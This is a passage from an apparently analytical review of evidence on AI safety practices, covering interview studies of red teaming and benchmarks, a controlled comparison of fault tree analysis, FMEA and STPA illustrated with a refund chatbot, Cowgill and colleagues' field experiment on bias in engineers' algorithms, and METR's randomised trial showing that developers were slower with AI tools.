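The developers also doubted that scores carry over to deployed systems. Once a benchmark is public, its questions can end up in the training data of new models. Eventually most models get nearly full marks, and the score no longer distinguishes between them. The harmful material that users encounter also changes. One developer mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. Li's interviewers had tried to keep the discussion to changes in harmful material, but the developers brought up leaked questions anyway, which makes it more likely that leaks are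 a real worry for them.

Only one of the five benchmark makers regularly updated his benchmark. The others had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to. One had lost motivation because he didn't know whether anyone was using his. Those in industry said their companies relied on internal tests instead of published benchmarks, and that these tests drew on red teaming, user logs and user feedback.

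Five interviews can establish that some developers neglect their benchmarks and suggest why, but not how common the neglect is. Even if Li's team had picked the developers at random, four out of five would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 28% to 99%. The disagreement about raters is based on the views of about three people. Li and colleagues call the study an early snapshot and acknowledge these weaknesses, but they still recommend that developers tie safety benchmarks closely to deployed systems. That may be good advice, but it needs more evidence than these interviews provide.

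### How the written process compares with the interviews

None of the three interview studies identifies a participant as an OpenAI employee or a tester in an OpenAI campaign. Differences between the interviews and OpenAI's paper are therefore not evidence that OpenAI ignores its own process.

| Step | OpenAI's paper | What interviewees described | How far the comparison holds |
|---|---|---|---|
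| Choosing testers | Outside experts who know the risk | Often junior staff; academics worked without experts from other fields | Weakly, as most of Ren's company participants were in-house testers |
| Access | Versions from early models to released products | Testing usually began after the software was built | Partly, but OpenAI does not say how often it uses each version |
| Instructions | Open-ended or structured | Some testers had to follow keyword lists | Poorly, as some lists reflected Chinese content rules |
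| Handing over findings | Staff compare findings with policies and may change them | Some sent reports to other departments; others faced pressure to go easy | Fails, since these are different employers |
| Creating evaluations | Testers' prompts become new automated tests | Many academics reused old datasets | Fails, since most academics had no product to maintain |
| Supporting testers | Mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent | Most employers gave no formal psychological support | Fails, since the interviews do not cover OpenAI's testers |

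The paper would be hard to contradict even with interviews from inside OpenAI. Ahmad and colleagues list the advantages and disadvantages of early and late testing without committing the company to either, and they set no minimum number of testers or days. OpenAI could squeeze a campaign into a single week, as it reportedly did with its safety tests of GPT-4o, and still be following the process in the paper.

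A fair comparison would require interviewing OpenAI's testers and the staff who receive their reports. Outside researchers rarely get such access to commercial red teams, as Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues point out in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024).

### The charge that red teaming is performative

Some critics think companies use red teaming mainly to look responsible. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, use the term "security theater", meaning visible precautions that reassure people without protecting them much. They examined six public red-teaming exercises, most of them run by AI companies, and surveyed the research literature. Only three of the exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour. Some paid testers with limited time kept returning to the same type of risk because they could easily get results there.

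Feffer and colleagues criticize only those who treat red teaming as an answer to every risk. They accept that companies may do it well privately, but they relied on public information, so they couldn't tell how often that happens.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that red teaming is "merely a performative exercise" unless the organisation tracks the findings, decides which matter most, fixes them and checks the fixes. They present no data from practitioners, but interviews can provide some evidence on whether companies meet this standard.

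The boss who wanted the blue team to win and the managers who stopped the weather test clearly fail this standard. The e-commerce company that aimed to be second least compliant probably does too. One of Li's interviewees believed that companies often publicise safety benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign". He was talking about benchmarks, though. The industry interviewees in the same study listed red teaming among the internal tests that inform real decisions, but had little use for published benchmarks in that work, so they weren't simply endorsing all safety testing.

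OpenAI also reports specific fixes. Testers of an early DALL-E system found a way around its safeguards against sexual images, and the company strengthened the safeguards before release. Testers of GPT-4o noticed that it sometimes imitated the user's voice, so OpenAI added new safeguards and tests. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's account of its own work, also includes case studies and acknowledges healthy scepticism about how well red teaming works. Both companies chose their own examples, so these are evidence that red teaming can improve a product, but not of how often it does.

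Companies also have commercial reasons to take the findings seriously. Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research but used no internal information, point out that business customers want chatbots that behave predictably. The first company to achieve this could win much of the market. This incentive is probably stronger for faults that customers would notice than for rare or distant harms.

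The evidence is too mixed to call red teaming as a whole performative. Some testers have improved products, and some managers have stopped tests whose results they disliked, but nobody in these studies counted how often either happens. A company could help by publishing how many serious problems each campaign found, how many the company fixed before release, and how many of the fixes passed a second test. If a red team found 40 serious problems and the company fixed 30, but six of the fixes failed, outsiders could ask why it had released the product with 16 problems unresolved. These figures would be misleading if a manager had told the testers to test less rigorously, so someone from outside the company would also have to speak to the testers.

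## A controlled experiment comparing hazard-analysis methods

Hazard analysis can start from a description of the design, earlier than red teaming, which usually starts once there is software to attack. Industry has more than 100 hazard-analysis techniques, although most analysts stick to a few. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared fault tree analysis, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) by having students apply them to the same systems.

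### Three methods on one chatbot

Suppose an online shop has a chatbot that can issue refunds. A language model reads the customer's messages, looks up the order in a database and sends refund commands to a payment service. Before paying, the payment service looks in the same database to check that the order qualifies.

Fault tree analysis, which engineers at Bell Laboratories developed in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, works back from a harm to its causes:

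1. Choose the harm, here a refund to a customer who is not entitled to one.
2. Work out which events would cause it, and join them with "and" or "or". The model has to send a wrong command, and the payment check has to let it through.
3. Break the events down into basic ones. The model may send a wrong command because the customer tricks it (A), because it misreads the refund policy (B) or because the database wrongly lists the item as returned (C). The check lets the command through if someone has switched it off (D) or if the database is wrong (C again).
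4. Find the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the harm.

Written as logic, the tree is:

harm = (A or B or C) and (D or C) = C or (A and D) or (B and D)

The minimal cut sets are C alone, A with D, and B with D. A customer who tricks the model gets nothing as long as the check is on, but a single database error gets past both safeguards. The tree covers only the harm at the top, so the shop needs another tree if it also worries about refusing refunds it owes.

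FMEA works forward from the failure of each part. The team lists the parts or their functions, asks how each could fail, and writes down the effect, the cause and how anyone would notice. It then scores severity, likelihood of occurrence and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the scores:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

With invented scores, part of the chatbot's table might look like this:

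| Part | Failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order database | Lists an unreturned item as returned | Shop pays a refund it does not owe | 6 | 3 | 8 | 144 |
| Language model | Approves a refund outside the policy | Customer receives a false promise | 4 | 7 | 4 | 112 |
| Payment service | Check stops running after an update | Wrong commands go through | 6 | 2 | 7 | 84 |

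The team deals with the highest numbers first. This can be a mistake, because a failure that would ruin the company but is rare and fairly easy to spot might score only 10 × 1 × 3 = 30.

Nancy Leveson has developed STPA since 2004. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works. The analyst starts with losses, such as the shop losing money or a customer going without a refund, and the hazards that could lead to them. The analyst then draws a diagram of which people and components give commands to which others, and what information comes back. In the example, the model sends commands to the payment service, which returns a confirmation, and a manager sets the refund policy and sees a weekly total.

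For each command, the analyst then asks whether it could be unsafe to leave it out, to give it when it shouldn't be given, to give it too early or late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. One unsafe control action would be sending a second refund command while the first is still pending. Finally, the analyst looks for possible causes. Perhaps the payment service is slow, no confirmation has arrived, and the customer complains that the money isn't there. The model sends the command again, and the shop pays twice. This can happen without any part breaking, because the model had no feedback that a refund was on its way. The manager has a similar problem, since a weekly total doesn't distinguish fraud from a busy week. A good FMEA team could think of the double refund too, but a table that deals with one part at a time makes it easier to miss.

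### The experiment in Stuttgart

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran their experiment at the University of Stuttgart in October and November 2014. The participants were 16 master's students and five undergraduates, all with some experience of software in embedded systems, the computers built into machines. Only five had any background in safety analysis. The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups of seven, and each group used all three methods, each time on a different system:

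| System | Fault tree analysis | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train door control | Group C | Group B | Group A |
| Anti-lock brakes | Group B | Group A | Group C |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Group A | Group C | Group B |

This arrangement prevents a method from looking good only because the strongest group used it or because it was applied to the easiest system. After a one-hour lecture on safety engineering, each group had two hours of training in a method, mostly practical exercises, and then two hours to analyse a system with it. Students wrote on paper templates so that differences between software tools would not affect the results. At the end of each task, the group merged its members' findings into one list.

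The lists contained software safety requirements, rules the software must follow to prevent a hazard. For the train, one might be to keep the doors shut while it is moving. The researchers measured effectiveness in two ways:

recall = requirements found with one method / requirements found with all methods

coverage = types of requirement found with one method / types found with all methods

For efficiency, they measured the time each group took. The averages were:

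| Measure | Fault tree analysis | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.231 | 0.326 | 0.443 |
| Coverage | 0.400 | 0.633 | 0.700 |
| Minutes | 88 | 94 | 116 |

All the differences in effectiveness were statistically significant, with p-values of 0.001 between STPA and fault trees, 0.021 between STPA and FMEA, and 0.044 between FMEA and fault trees. STPA also took significantly longer than either alternative. In questionnaires, the students rated the methods about equally easy to use and understand. They rated STPA more applicable than FMEA (p = 0.003), although the paper's abstract reports no difference.

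### How far to trust the result

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner acknowledge that their 21 students are a small sample and may not represent professionals. They also mention the risks that the experimenters influenced the students, that the students improved with practice and that groups shared their results. The sample for effectiveness is even smaller, because those scores come from the groups' nine final lists, three per method.

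The paper's recall measure is also unusual. The three averages add up to 1, so the researchers apparently counted a requirement again whenever another method produced it. Recall is therefore each method's share of all the requirements the students wrote down, not the share of the real hazards it uncovered. A group could raise its score with trivial requirements, and any gain for one method lowered the scores of the others. Coverage has a different weakness, because the researchers sorted requirements into types partly by using Leveson's classification of control flaws, which probably suits the method she developed.

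The finding that STPA is less efficient depends on measuring time alone. STPA was the most efficient method when measured by time per requirement. If the three groups analysing a system found 100 requirements between them, the STPA group would on average have found about 44, or one every 2.6 minutes, compared with one every 2.9 minutes for FMEA and 3.8 for fault trees. The two-hour limit may also have put STPA at a disadvantage, since the published mean, median and standard deviation imply that the STPA groups took 112, 115 and 120 minutes.

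The experiment is decent evidence that beginners write longer and more varied lists with STPA, but weaker evidence that they find more of the hazards that matter. It involved conventional control systems with clear commands and sensors, so the results might differ for a language model that customers can argue with.

### Repeating the trial

Another team could repeat the experiment because Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe the procedure in detail and put their questionnaires and data online. That team could recruit professionals, as Jung and others did when they repeated an earlier experiment on two kinds of fault tree. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner report that the first run had seven academic staff and the second had eleven people from industry.

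To compare the methods fairly, researchers would have to hold several things constant:

- the description of each system and how much detail it contains;
- the hours of training and the quality of the practice examples;
- the time limit, the templates and the size of the groups;
- the rules for deciding what counts as a separate requirement.

If the system was the refund chatbot, researchers would also need to freeze the version of the language model, because an update could give later groups a different product to analyse. The scoring would be better if independent experts listed serious hazards in advance and marked the groups' answers without knowing which method each group had used. Adding groups would help more than enlarging them, because each group produces only one list, whatever its size.

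### Whether AI teams would use the methods

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 30 people at six companies about FMEA and STPA. All worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, but only two were engineers. The others were researchers, advisers and managers. The interviewer spent about five minutes introducing each method, with a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. The interviewer and participant then discussed the method for ten minutes, and the participant talked through how they would apply it to an AI system they had assessed before.

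Participants liked the structure of both methods. With FMEA, they could easily name failures but had trouble dividing a large model into functions because, as one researcher put it, "the boundaries are not there anymore". Another had said earlier that you often can't tell whether a future harm is 10% or 90% likely, which would make FMEA's scores hard to fill in. Participants liked that STPA starts with the people who could be affected, but they expected it to need more coordination between teams and wanted concrete evidence that it worked. A product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Product teams earned recognition for launches, and at some companies ethics reviews were optional.

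The participants' praise is weak evidence, because nobody can judge a method well after five minutes and it is easy to agree that structure is useful. None of them had expertise in safety engineering, and they didn't have time to discuss the last step of STPA properly. Their doubts about incentives are more credible, because they had all been in their jobs for at least a year and were describing their own workplaces.

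Martelaro and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University heard similar doubts. Only one of their eight interviewees described a formal process that the company tracked. Formal methods were mostly confined to regulated industries such as aerospace and finance, and some organisations avoided looking for hazards because they might be blamed for knowing about them. One company knew of specialised software but would not pay for it, so the team used spreadsheets. A university instructor taught fault tree analysis but saw no sign that students used it in later work. The Stuttgart students produced their lists after two hours of training per method, so learning the basics is probably not the main obstacle. But a consultant's client struggled to train its staff in STPA, and real products are much larger than the train door used in the experiment.

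### Handing part of the work to a language model

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, argue that AI developers rarely use these methods because the methods take too much time and expertise, and that language models could reduce the need for both. Their evidence on adoption comes largely from the interviews by Rismani's and Martelaro's teams, so it adds little to those studies. Their new contribution is a demonstration of STPA with GPT-4o on a chatbot that recommends hiking trails.

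With the model's help, Hong and colleagues identified 20 groups of people with an interest in the chatbot, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards. Analysing the losses took the model a few minutes and cost less than $2. The model then helped merge the hazards into 50, and a person decided how detailed they should be. Some were sensible to prepare for, such as the chatbot recommending trails in dangerous conditions, but the lack of a central dashboard was also listed, which is more a missing feature than a hazard.

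The researchers designed safeguards for three of the 50 hazards, including a dashboard to monitor the chatbot. STPA looks at people as well as software, and when the researchers applied its later steps to their design, they realised that they hadn't made sure anyone would check the dashboard regularly.

Hong and colleagues admit that the analysis can quickly become unmanageable and that developers may rely too heavily on the model. Reading 1,159 hazards at one a minute would take more than 19 hours, so reviewing the hazards would use up some of the time saved in writing them. The researchers also chose the example and judged the output themselves, and did not compare the output with an analysis by people working without a model.

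Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of their proposal in which people do a hazard analysis with and without a language model. Most related research tests the models' output. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, built a free STPA tool and report high accuracy on models of real systems. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) tested language models on HAZOP, a method that uses guide words to prompt people to think of ways a process could go wrong, and found that only 19% to 37% of the models' scenarios were valid. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark based on car-industry records of one type of malfunction, found that nine leading models described plausible hazards but could not reliably classify the risks.

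Hong and colleagues want developers to correct such errors, but experiments on related tasks suggest that people often don't. In *The impact of LLM generated models on novice domain modelers* (2026), students received an AI-generated draft of a domain model, which describes the concepts a program has to represent. They kept 85% of the correct concepts and 67% of the incorrect ones. Garcia et al. (2026) found that students finished a software requirements task in 6 minutes with a language model and in 12 minutes without one. Two professors who inspected the results found major quality problems. Both experiments tested students on other tasks, but a hazard list with the same faults could give a team false confidence.

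*Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) uses a design that researchers could adapt to study hazard analysis. One group of participants alternates between fixing security flaws by hand and with a language model, and a second group fixes the same flaws with the conditions reversed. The researchers check separately whether a repair passes the visible tests and whether it removes the flaw. A study of hazard analysis could likewise check separately whether a list of hazards looks complete and whether it contains the serious ones.

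### A 12-week trial without a comparison group

In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues published a much longer trial of a different method in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. The method is meant to establish whether the person who approves an AI system understands the case for its safety. The researchers worry that AI-generated documents can look coherent even if nobody involved understands them.

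The trial concerned RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. Its chief executive wanted to use an AI coding agent to write the robots' software. For 12 weeks, a team of four played the safety experts and the decision-maker, with support from a research leader and the method's developer. Under the method, decision-makers must show they can explain, challenge and revise the safety argument, and predict how it would hold up if circumstances changed. They also record what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it.

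The team first considered letting the whole company use the agent, relying on a published safety case from Google DeepMind. That case assumed Google's own oversight and, on one reading, covered only harms above $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. The team restricted the agent to product developers and designed more safeguards. It also changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in safeguards and evidence.

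Barrett and colleagues credit the method with these changes, but they had no comparison group, so they cannot tell what the same people would have done with an ordinary safety case. In their list of activities, the narrower scope and the first redesign come before most of the analyses that were new to the method. One of them had also led an earlier review of Google DeepMind's case, so the team knew about many of its weaknesses from the start.

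The trial showed that a small team can carry out most of the steps, and it revealed where the method needs more guidance. When team members wrote down what a decision-maker should understand, they found gaps in their own understanding, even though they had helped write the analysis. They might have found the same gaps by explaining the case to a colleague. The team also wrote tests of understanding, but nobody took them, so the trial doesn't show whether the tests would identify a manager who had only skimmed the documents.

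A single comparison team would not show which method is better, because one team may be more skilled than the other. Even three teams per method would require 288 person-weeks if all 24 people worked full time, or about five and a half years of one person's time. The Stuttgart researchers needed each student for about 13 hours.

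## A field experiment with about 400 AI engineers

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 machine learning engineers each write an algorithm of the kind an employer might use to screen job applicants, and randomly varied the conditions the engineers worked under. The experiment was much larger than the Stuttgart one on hazard analysis, which yielded nine lists of requirements, or the RobotCorp trial, which had one team. The researchers wanted to find out whether such algorithms discriminate mainly because of skewed training data or because of programmers' own prejudices, and what a manager could do about it.

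### The engineers, the task and the pay

About 80% of the engineers were attending a machine learning bootcamp at a large research university, where the researchers ran the experiment in spring and again in autumn. These participants averaged 1.2 years of work experience, and 31% had been software engineers at a household-name company. The rest were 60 freelancers from an online platform, who averaged nearly four years' experience. The paper gives their share as 20%, but 60 out of 400 is 15%. When Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) registered the trial, they planned to hire 200 software developers, so the results depend more on students than they intended.

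Each engineer had to predict people's maths scores from the sort of biographical details found on a job application. Their training data was part of an international OECD survey of adults' skills. They then applied their algorithm to 20,000 other people, whose true scores the researchers knew.

The students did the task as homework graded on accuracy, and the freelancers competed for prizes and bonuses that also depended on accuracy. Nobody was rewarded for fairness itself, but the 20,000 people were a representative sample, so an engineer whose algorithm underrated women would lose accuracy and therefore marks or money.

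The researchers randomly assigned each engineer to one of four conditions:

| Condition | Training data | Extra material | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Skewed against women | None | Baseline |
| Better data | Representative | None | Less bias and more hours worked |
| Reminder | Skewed against women | A non-technical note that algorithms can be biased | More accurate, with little of the gain due to less bias |
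| Reminder and advice | Skewed against women | The same note and a short, jargon-free paper on correcting the data | Mixed; most engineers did not follow the advice |

Within each condition, the researchers also randomly assigned students a higher or lower accuracy threshold for passing, and more or less extra credit for the same improvement.

The skewed data had selection bias. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all women score 300 on the test and half score 200, for an average of 250. If half of the high scorers are missing from the training data, the women in it average 233. An algorithm trained on this data will tend to rate women about 17 points too low, even if its author has no prejudice. One remedy is to count each remaining high scorer twice, which brings the average back to 250. But the engineer first has to realise that people are missing and work out which ones.

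### Checking 8.2 million predictions

Because the researchers had the true scores, they could calculate how far off each prediction was and whether the errors differed between women and men. Employers can rarely do this, since they don't find out how the applicants they rejected would have performed.

The algorithms also scored pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender, so if the woman received a lower score, gender alone was responsible. This audit misses some discrimination, however. An algorithm that doesn't use gender will give both applicants the same score, but it can still underrate women, for example by marking down everyone who trained as a nurse. Comparing predictions with true scores can reveal that problem, so it was sensible to use both measures.

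The 8.2 million predictions came from about 410 engineers, 20,000 from each. All of one engineer's predictions share the faults of the same algorithm, so the sample for comparing the conditions is about 400, or roughly 100 engineers per condition if the groups were equal. A total of 400 is still very large for a study of developers.

### Better data and harder work

Cowgill and colleagues found that biased predictions were mostly due to biased training data. They attribute about a third of the benefit of better data to the engineers' own effort, because engineers who received better data worked longer and responded more to incentives. For example, if better data reduced an algorithm's error by nine points, about three of those points would come from the extra work. They think engineers put in more effort because an hour's work achieves more when the data is good.

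The one-third figure is the only effect size in the four-page paper. Cowgill and colleagues refer readers to a 44-page manuscript for the rest. A manager who read only the short paper would learn which interventions seemed to help, but not whether they helped enough to justify the cost.

The one-third figure is less certain than the main finding because the engineers chose how long to work, whereas the researchers assigned the better data at random. Those who worked longest may have differed in other ways, such as skill or interest. The random incentives reduce this problem, since they gave some engineers a reason to work harder whatever their ability. But they also split the engineers into 16 combinations of condition, threshold and credit, with only about 20 people in each.

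The registration provides little support for this finding. The paper describes the trial as preregistered, but Cowgill and Dell'Acqua registered it on 20 May 2019, 17 days after it began. The public entry also does not list hours worked as an outcome. The effort explanation is plausible but needs testing in a second experiment.

Some readers have also confused effort with prejudice. Paula Klein, reporting on a seminar Cowgill gave at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, writes that both biased data and biased programmers affected the outcome. But her reason, that data, effort and incentives reinforce one another, is about how hard the programmers worked, not whether they were prejudiced.

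### Whether it mattered who wrote the code

The researchers found no evidence that algorithms were less biased when written by women, by members of minorities, or by engineers who showed little bias on a psychological test of how readily people associate gender with careers. This result is stronger for women than for some of the minorities. About 29% of the engineers (roughly 115 people) were women, but only about 5% (around 20 people) were Black or Latino, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in that group.

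However, two men's errors were more likely to be correlated with each other, which matters if a company averages several people's predictions. If two engineers' errors each have variance σ² and correlation ρ, then:

variance of the averaged error = σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2

To use invented figures, averaging removes 10% of the variance when the correlation is 0.8 and 20% when it is 0.6. Averaging across genders therefore improved the predictions. But the researchers combined the predictions afterwards, and the engineers did not build anything together. The result supports getting separate analyses from different people, but is much weaker evidence that a mixed-gender team would write a fairer algorithm.

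The technology news site VentureBeat misinterpreted these findings and had to correct its headline and article. The article's web address still contains the claim that white men are the worst at reducing AI bias.

### Reminders and advice

A reminder is about the cheapest intervention a manager could try, and it did make the algorithms more accurate. But the gain came mainly from lower variance and not from lower bias. In statistics, bias is the average error in one direction, and variance is how widely the errors scatter around that average:

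mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose an algorithm rates women 15 points too low on average, and its errors have a standard deviation of 20 points. The mean squared error is 15² + 20² = 625. If a reminder about bias makes the engineer more careful and the standard deviation falls to 15, the mean squared error drops by 28%, to 450, but the algorithm still rates women 15 points too low. A company that measured only accuracy would wrongly conclude that the reminder had reduced bias.

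Engineers who understood the technical advice reduced the bias in their algorithms, but most did not follow it and produced worse algorithms than engineers who had received only the reminder. It is unclear whether the advice caused the success of those who understood it, because they may have been better programmers who would have done well without it.

Cowgill and Dell'Acqua had anticipated this in the registration, where they wrote that programmers might not understand the techniques, might ignore them, or might apply them incorrectly. The advice itself may have been good. An AI company that sends its engineers a guide to hazard analysis should therefore check whether they use it correctly before counting the guide as a safeguard.

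### Prompts for documenting models

Researchers have also tried to change how developers document their models. A model card is a short document with recommended sections on a model's intended uses, training data, test results and ethical risks. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, examined the documentation of 132 models. Only 35% of the models had documentation that discussed bias or ethics at all, and less than 10% had documentation that described how the developers had measured or dealt with ethical problems.

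Hugging Face already labelled each model's description a "Model Card" and offered training on how to write one. The label and training apparently made little difference, since the descriptions there contained about as much information as those of models on the code-sharing site GitHub whose developers had not mentioned model cards.

Bhat and colleagues thought developers needed encouragement while they were still building the model. They created DocML, an add-on for computational notebooks, which data scientists use to keep code, results and notes in one document. DocML displays the recommended sections next to the code, explains each one and links to good examples. It also warns authors about empty sections before they export the card, and can link each section to the code it describes.

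To test DocML, the researchers randomly split 16 people who had shared a model before into two groups of eight and gave the tool to only one group. Everyone first read about model cards. Participants then had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and document their choice, and another 20 to build a new model and update the documentation.

Three of the eight people in the DocML group added something about ethics, such as that the model used data on race. Nobody in the other group did. If the tool had no effect, there would still be a 10% chance that all three people who wrote about ethics were in the DocML group. Because of a technical fault, one of the three could use the tool only at the end of the second task.

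The documentation that participants received also contradicted the code in three places, and the researchers had not told them about this. DocML made no visible difference to how many of these contradictions participants corrected. Its users corrected 9 of a possible 24 in total, compared with 10 in the other group.

Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment was not a good test of nudging, because they had just reminded both groups about model cards. Even after that reminder, the group without the tool wrote nothing about ethics. Prompts that appear during the work may be more effective than a reminder beforehand, and some practitioners hoped fairness checklists would work this way. But a study of 16 people is too small to establish this, and developers can fill in the ethics section of a model card without making the model any safer.

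### Running such an experiment in a frontier lab

The engineers in Cowgill's experiment worked alone on a problem with known answers. Staff who test whether a general-purpose model could help with a cyberattack may work in teams and under a deadline, and may never find out what they missed, so the effects could be quite different for them. A reminder about bias might help a student with a homework assignment but not a security specialist who already thinks about attacks all day. A bonus might also increase effort less if a coding agent does most of the programming, because the bonus wouldn't make the agent work longer.

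The finding that most engineers did not follow the advice seems more likely to hold in other settings. It doesn't depend much on the task, and it fits interviewees' reports that their colleagues found some hazard-analysis methods too complicated. The effort effect could also appear in red teaming. Testers who can use only the public version of a chatbot may give up sooner than testers who can also see its internal logs. A lab could check this by randomly assigning testers to the two kinds of access and recording the hours they work and the faults they find.

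To count what testers miss, the researchers would need to know the right answers, as Cowgill's team did. They could train ten harmful behaviours into a copy of a model, or put known errors into a draft safety report, and see how many each tester finds. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, so someone other than the method's inventor should choose them.

Such an experiment would also need enough people. Suppose engineers normally find a planted fault half the time, and a new tool raises this to 70%. If each engineer looked for one fault, the researchers would need about 90 engineers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Few safety teams could spare 180 people. The researchers could use far fewer if each engineer checked several systems, some with the tool and some without it, in random order.

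That design works only for things the researchers can take away again, which excludes training courses, because people can't unlearn a course before the next task. A lab could instead introduce the course to its teams in random order over several months, and compare the teams that have taken it with those still waiting.

Experiments could also include managers, because they often decide what happens to a tester's findings. In *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (2020), participants played a manager deciding whether to use AI for hiring or lending, and the researchers randomly varied what participants read about AI bias. A lab could similarly show managers the same test results with or without a statement from the red team, and ask whether they would release the model.

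Withholding a safety measure from half the staff would be seriously objectionable if the measure were known to work, but an untested measure can make things worse. Engineers in Cowgill's experiment did worse with the reminder and advice than with the reminder alone, so giving everyone the advice would have been a mistake. Testers can also practise on copies of a model that no customer uses, so that the experiment puts nobody at risk.

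A more practical problem is that colleagues talk to each other. Cowgill's team had to adapt its design in case students cheated or passed on materials to classmates in other conditions. If engineers in a lab shared a useful tool with the comparison group, the tool would appear less effective than it was. Assigning whole teams instead of individuals would reduce sharing, but a single lab may not have enough teams working on the same kind of test.

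## METR's randomised trials of developers working with AI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has run several trials to find out whether AI tools make programmers faster. Although the trials don't measure safety, they are relevant to the study of safety work because they are the best-documented attempt at a repeatable experiment on how developers do their normal jobs. Researchers who tested a safety practice in the same way would face many of the same difficulties.

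*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to save them time, and afterwards they believed it had. A follow-up with newer tools suggested that AI made developers faster, but METR does not trust this result because so many developers disliked working without AI by then.

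### How the 2025 trial worked

The 16 developers all contributed regularly to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and the project contained 1.1 million lines of code. The researchers paid them $150 an hour. They stopped collecting work from three other developers, two because their projects had paused and one because of widespread cheating.

Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. One task was to fix a sentence-splitting program that counted every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer expected the repair to take an hour without AI or 45 minutes with it. The task was assigned to be done without AI, and it took 24 minutes.

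On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tools or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers usually recorded their screens. They submitted the finished code to their project, where another developer typically reviewed it, and reported how long they had worked before and after the review. They finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

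The researchers timed tasks that developers had described in advance because other measures of productivity are easy to inflate. Earlier studies of real work counted lines of code or submitted changes and found increases of 14% to 51%, but a developer with an AI tool may write longer code that does the same thing, or split one change into three. Other experiments measured time, but on artificial exercises. In one, programmers built a very basic web server 56% faster with AI, perhaps partly because the model's training data included many such servers.

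### Why the coin decided tasks and not people

The researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each task, so every developer worked under both conditions. This let them compare each person's tasks with AI to the same person's tasks without it. If they had instead split the developers into an AI group and a non-AI group of eight each, a couple of slow workers could have decided the result. Suppose, as an invented example, that 14 developers take an hour per task and two take two hours. If both slow developers are assigned to the AI group, its average is 1.25 hours, and AI appears to make people 25% slower even if it has no effect.

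This design has weaknesses. Developers always knew whether they could use AI, and several thought the trial had led them to use it more than was sensible. They also chose the order of their tasks after the coin flips, so they could have done the tasks without AI while fresh and left the others until they were tired, although nobody reported doing so. The trial also cannot detect slow changes in a person. If relying on AI gradually weakened a developer's skills, the tasks without AI would take longer, and AI would look better by comparison.

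### From completion times to 19% slower

Becker and colleagues estimated the effect of AI with a regression:

log T = a + b × AI + d × log F + u

T is the time a task took. AI is 1 if the coin allowed AI and 0 if it did not. F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and u covers everything else that made a task quick or slow. The researchers used logarithms because AI is more likely to change a task's length by some percentage than by a fixed number of minutes. To turn the coefficient b back into a percentage:

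change in time = exp(b) − 1

A value of b = 0.174 gives exp(0.174) − 1 = 0.19, so tasks took 19% longer. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%.

The equation includes the forecast because the tasks randomly assigned to the AI condition happened to be slightly harder. Developers had expected those tasks to take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. Without any adjustment, the average time was 34% longer with AI. Adjusting for the forecasts is safe because developers made them before the coin flip.

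Several checks also supported the finding of a slowdown. For the tasks with usable recordings, the researchers replaced the developers' reported times with the length of the recordings and got a slowdown of 25% instead of 24%. They labelled 54 recordings of tasks where AI was not allowed and found that developers had used it in three. About 12% of tasks had not been through review by the end of the trial, so the researchers estimated how long any corrections would take. Under extreme assumptions about those corrections, the slowdown was still between 14% and 23%.

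### What the developers believed

Before the trial, the researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result. Almost everybody was too optimistic:

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Length of a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' prediction | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
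| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

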